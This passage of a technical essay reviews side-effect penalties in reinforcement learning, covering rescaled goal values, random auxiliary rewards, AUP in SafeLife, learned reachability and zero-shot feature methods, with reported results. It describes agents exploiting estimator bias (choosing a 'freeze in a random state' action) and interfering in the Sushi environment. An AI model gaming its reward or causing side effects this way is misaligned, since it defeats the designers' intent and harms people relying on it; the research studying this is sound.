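The weights in the average change too. If the designer draws goals from ρ, goal g has weight ρ(g) and a reward of 1/ρ(g), so the two factors cancel. In a finite world, the average rescaled ability is then the sum of R(s;g) over all states g, regardless of which states were common in the data. On the track, this sum is about 10, roughly the number of separate places the robot can choose between, and the damaged wheel halves it.

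Rescaling doesn't make the goal indicator for b usable, because an agent in b has an infinite rescaled value for that goal and any other state is infinitely worse by comparison. A usable return bound needs a region of fixed size around b, with the same limits as for any goal that many states satisfy. In a deterministic world where the agent can reach any goal exactly, all the rescaled values are infinite, so a fixed region is again the better choice.

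Estimating the rescaled values is also difficult, because a network has to be accurate both near the goal, where the values are very high, and everywhere else, where they are low. Blier and Ollivier's methods failed to learn a task in which a robot arm pushes an object. Hindsight experience replay, which learns from a state the agent happened to reach as if it had been the goal, did learn the task.

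Hindsight experience replay has a bias that matters for side-effect penalties. Blier and Ollivier added an action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there permanently. An agent trained with the technique learned to choose this action every time, because the action had led to many different goals. A penalty based on the technique's estimates could therefore count being frozen in a random state as keeping options open. They proved that the bias disappears in deterministic worlds where the agent can reach every goal from every state, but a world with irreversible side effects doesn't meet that condition.

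### Random rewards on a fine grid

Dense random rewards also lose their effect as the states become finer. Suppose the designer divides the track into 100,000 cells, each with its own independent reward between 0 and 1, and noise spreads the robot over 10,000 of them. The robot's expected reward is the average of those 10,000 rewards, which has a standard deviation of 0.003. Wherever the robot aims, it can expect almost exactly 0.5, so hardly any accident would change its ability. White noise avoids this because its variance in each state is 1/ρ(s), so the rewards grow as the cells shrink, and the variance of the average over the same stretch of track stays at 10.

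Learning the values is still a problem, because the agent can't predict the next reward from the ones it has seen. *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2024) states that completely random functions are incompressible. No summary of such a reward can be much shorter than the full list of its values. In large worlds, researchers therefore use a neural network with random weights to compute the reward from the agent's observation. Similar observations then usually get similar rewards.

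### The learned future-task reward

Krakovna and colleagues kept goal states but replaced the table of reachability values with a network. One half of the network turns the agent's state into five numbers, and the other half does the same for the goal. The network multiplies the matching numbers, adds up the products and squashes the sum to between 0 and 1, which gives an estimate of R(s;y). Whenever the agent moves from x to x′, training goes through these steps:

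1. Draw 10 goals from a store of 100 states the agent has visited.
2. For each goal, adjust the estimate for x towards γ times the best estimate from x′.
3. If the agent meets a state that is not in the store, put it in place of a random stored state with probability 0.01.

The store makes the task distribution depend on which states the agent visits. Each time the agent reaches a state that isn't stored, each stored state has a one-in-10,000 chance of being overwritten, so it lasts for about 10,000 such encounters on average. Training ran for 50,000 episodes, or 100,000 in Soko-coin. States the agent no longer visits gradually drop out of the distribution, even if a person might still want them.

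The network prevented side effects less reliably than exact values did. Side effects rose from 0 to 0.12 per episode in Vase, to 0.22 in Box and to 0.53 in Soko-coin with two boxes. The exact method ran out of memory in a version with three boxes. Agents using the network averaged 1.04 side effects there, compared with 3 for an agent with no bonus. Some of the increase may come from other changes, because the network agents used a γ of 0.95 instead of 0.99, and the researchers accepted any β that preserved 90% of the task reward instead of all of it.

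In Sushi, the network agent interfered in 64% of episodes without a baseline and in 5% with the inaction baseline. The agent with exact values and no baseline always interfered, so the network's estimation errors reduced bad behaviour as well as good. Without a baseline, the network agent still had an incentive to take the sushi but followed it less consistently.

### One auxiliary reward in SafeLife

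*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much larger test world based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain patterns, while green patterns, which are often fragile, do not affect its reward. Because a disturbance can spread, the benchmark keeps the world running after the agent finishes and measures how far the green cells differ from what inaction would have produced. Some levels also contain spawners, which create new cells at random. Wainwright and Eckersley warned that reachability penalties are especially difficult to use in these levels because nearly every state the agent visits is unique.

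Turner and colleagues brought AUP to SafeLife in 2020 with a single auxiliary reward, which they produced as follows:

1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps and stores its observations.
2. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and reconstruct it, learns to reduce each observation to one number.
3. That number becomes the auxiliary reward, and another network spends a million steps learning its action values.
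4. The agent trains on its real task for 3.9 million steps, while the penalty weight λ rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

The table compares this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
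| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

A cruder penalty on the number of changed cells led to fewer side effects than AUP in two of the three tasks without spawners. Those tasks therefore give little evidence that AUP's benefit comes from considering other tasks. With spawners, the cruder penalty made the agent wander and usually earn no reward, because the world kept changing regardless of what the agent did, while AUP achieved some of its best results.

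The auxiliary reward is random in a weaker sense than in the gridworlds, where each state's reward was drawn at random. Here, the exploration and the autoencoder's training involved chance, but the autoencoder was trained to pick out whatever best distinguished one observation from another. Turner and colleagues also tried an untrained reward, a weighted sum of the brightness values in a shrunken image, with weights drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It cut side effects by 48% in the levels with spawners but had no effect when the task was to remove patterns.

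These sums are strongly correlated with each other because all the weights are positive, so every draw partly measures the total brightness of the image. If the brightness values vary independently and by the same amount, the rewards from any two draws have a correlation of about 0.75, compared with close to 0 for the dense random rewards used in gridworlds.

Turner and colleagues also tested two, four and eight auxiliary rewards, and were surprised that using more than two worked poorly. Additional rewards had reduced side effects in the 2019 gridworlds. But the encoder appears to have kept its single output in this test. If so, the extra rewards were copies or positive multiples of the first, and the test varied the number of value networks rather than the number of tasks. In a separate test, they enlarged the encoder's output to 4, 16 and 64 numbers and used random weighted sums of them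 as rewards. This mostly increased side effects, and the value networks had more trouble learning these rewards.

That a single reward worked is consistent with the earlier argument that optimal values are correlated across rewards. But the agent isn't penalized for damage that leaves this one value unchanged, and the benchmark scored only the green cells. No agent in the study used goal states, so we can't tell from the results which kind of task works better at this scale.

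### Agents trained before anyone chooses a reward

A designer who wants to check thousands of tasks cannot train a separate network for each. Zero-shot reinforcement learning offers a cheaper way, because a single trained system can estimate the value of any reward given to it later. Most such systems describe each state by a short list of features φ(s) and approximate the reward by a weighted sum,

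r(s) ≈ φ(s) · z,

where z is a list of weights found by regression. The system then follows a policy π_z that it has already learned for those weights. As *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes, this policy is optimal if the reward is exactly a weighted sum of the features.

Neither goal indicators nor white noise comes close to meeting that condition. With 50 features and 10,000 equally common states, the best weighted sum of the features captures on average only 0.5% of the squared size of either kind of reward. The agent may still act well, because z can identify the task even when it describes the reward badly. Ollivier proved that the best policy for a given z is the optimal one for the average of all the rewards that lead to that z. Under white noise, this average is φ(s) · z. If every task is a goal and no two states have the same features,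 z identifies the goal and the average is that goal's reward. The best policy for a given z can therefore depend on which tasks the trainer expects.

Ollivier also derived a way to train the features for each kind of task. For dense Gaussian rewards, the algorithm never has to draw a full reward function. It repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random z.
2. Improve π_z for the reward φ(s) · z.
3. Estimate how much time π_z spends in each state.
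4. Change the features to increase φ(s) · z in the states where π_z spends its time.

For scattered rewards, the algorithm draws a few goals with random weights and computes z from those goals' features. It then adjusts the features so that π_z spends more time at goals with positive weights and less at goals with negative weights. To train on a mixture, it can alternate between the two procedures.

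Under dense Gaussian rewards, a single feature can end up distinguishing only two states, because steps 2 and 4 reinforce each other. When z is positive, the agent goes to the state where the feature is highest, and step 4 raises it further there. When z is negative, the agent goes to the state where it is lowest, and step 4 lowers it further. The feature's values at the other states don't change, so they shrink towards 0 relative to these two. Rewards that vary smoothly between neighbouring states have the same result, except that the two states end up further apart, because neighbouring states would provide much the same information.

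A penalty that relied on such a feature would miss most damage. With 1,000 states and standard Gaussian rewards, the agent would get the larger of two random rewards, 0.56 on average, although the best state would give about 3.24. An accident could cut off half of the world without changing the learned values, as long as those two states remained reachable. Ollivier ran no experiments on the suggested mixture of dense and sparse rewards and considered it unclear how much the mixture would help.

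### Training on one kind of task and testing on another

Frans and colleagues ran the most direct test of how well one kind of task prepares an agent for another. Their system summarises 32 examples of states and their rewards in a code, then follows a policy trained for that code. They trained it on recorded movements of a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, using three kinds of reward: reaching a goal, a random linear function of the state, and the output of a small random network. Every version received the same amount of training. The table shows average scores over five random seeds.

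| Training rewards | Reach a goal | Move in a direction | Procedural noise | Follow a path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals only | 66.0 | 6.6 | 23.5 | 8.3 |
| Linear only | 6.0 | 55.5 | 14.4 | 50.5 |
| Network only | 24.0 | −6.6 | 18.5 | 65.4 |
| Goals and linear | 54.0 | 67.1 | 10.7 | 55.8 |
| All three | 48.8 | 55.2 | 21.3 | 63.8 |

Training on goals did not prepare the robot to keep moving in one direction. Training on linear rewards did not prepare it to reach a goal, partly because the experiment's linear rewards left out the robot's position in the maze. Training on a mixture of all three kinds gave the highest total score. Its score on goals was about a quarter lower than with goals-only training, with a third as much practice on them.

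The procedural noise reward assigns a value everywhere, yet the agent trained only on goals did as well on it as any other agent, within the variation between seeds. The results therefore don't divide simply between goals and dense rewards. This is probably because the best plan under procedural noise is often to find a good spot and stay there, while a reward for moving in a direction has no such spot.

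These scores measure behaviour, but they matter for estimating penalties because a learned value reflects what the learned policy can do. If an agent scores 6.6 out of 100 at moving in a direction, an accurate estimate of its ability would barely fall even if an accident made that movement impossible. A small estimated loss on an unfamiliar task may therefore mean only that the agent was bad at it to begin with. The designer should check that the agent can do a task from the baseline state before relying on that task to detect damage.

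No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 repeats this cross-test. Some researchers have instead tried to learn features without choosing tasks first. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) trains features to predict the features of the next state, adds a term that keeps them from all becoming alike, and gets competitive results. This removes the choice of tasks for learning features, but the designer of a penalty still has to choose which tasks it checks and how much each one counts.

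*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) found optimisation problems in a leading zero-shot method and proposed a simpler one. The simpler method learns values for the fixed policy that produced the data, then improves on that policy by one step. A fixed policy's values add up across states, so its values for goal indicators would determine its value for every other reward. But a penalty should measure how well the agent could do after an accident if it tried, and one using these values would measure how well the old policy copes.

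Some features are unsuitable for detecting irreversible damage. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes a method that learns from goal-reaching and then fits other rewards by regression. The method places states in a space where the straight-line distance from one state to another approximates the number of steps between them. Straight-line distance is the same in both directions, so restoring a broken vase would appear to take as many steps as breaking it.

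The training data can also distort a penalty. Jeen (2024) found in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that a zero-shot system trained on small or poor datasets predicted higher values even though its policies performed badly, because it overestimated the value of actions missing from the data. If the data contain no accidents, the system could overestimate what the agent can still do after one, and the penalty would be too small. Jeen's remedy lowers the values of actions that are not in the data, but in a penalty this could make harmless, unfamiliar states look like damage.
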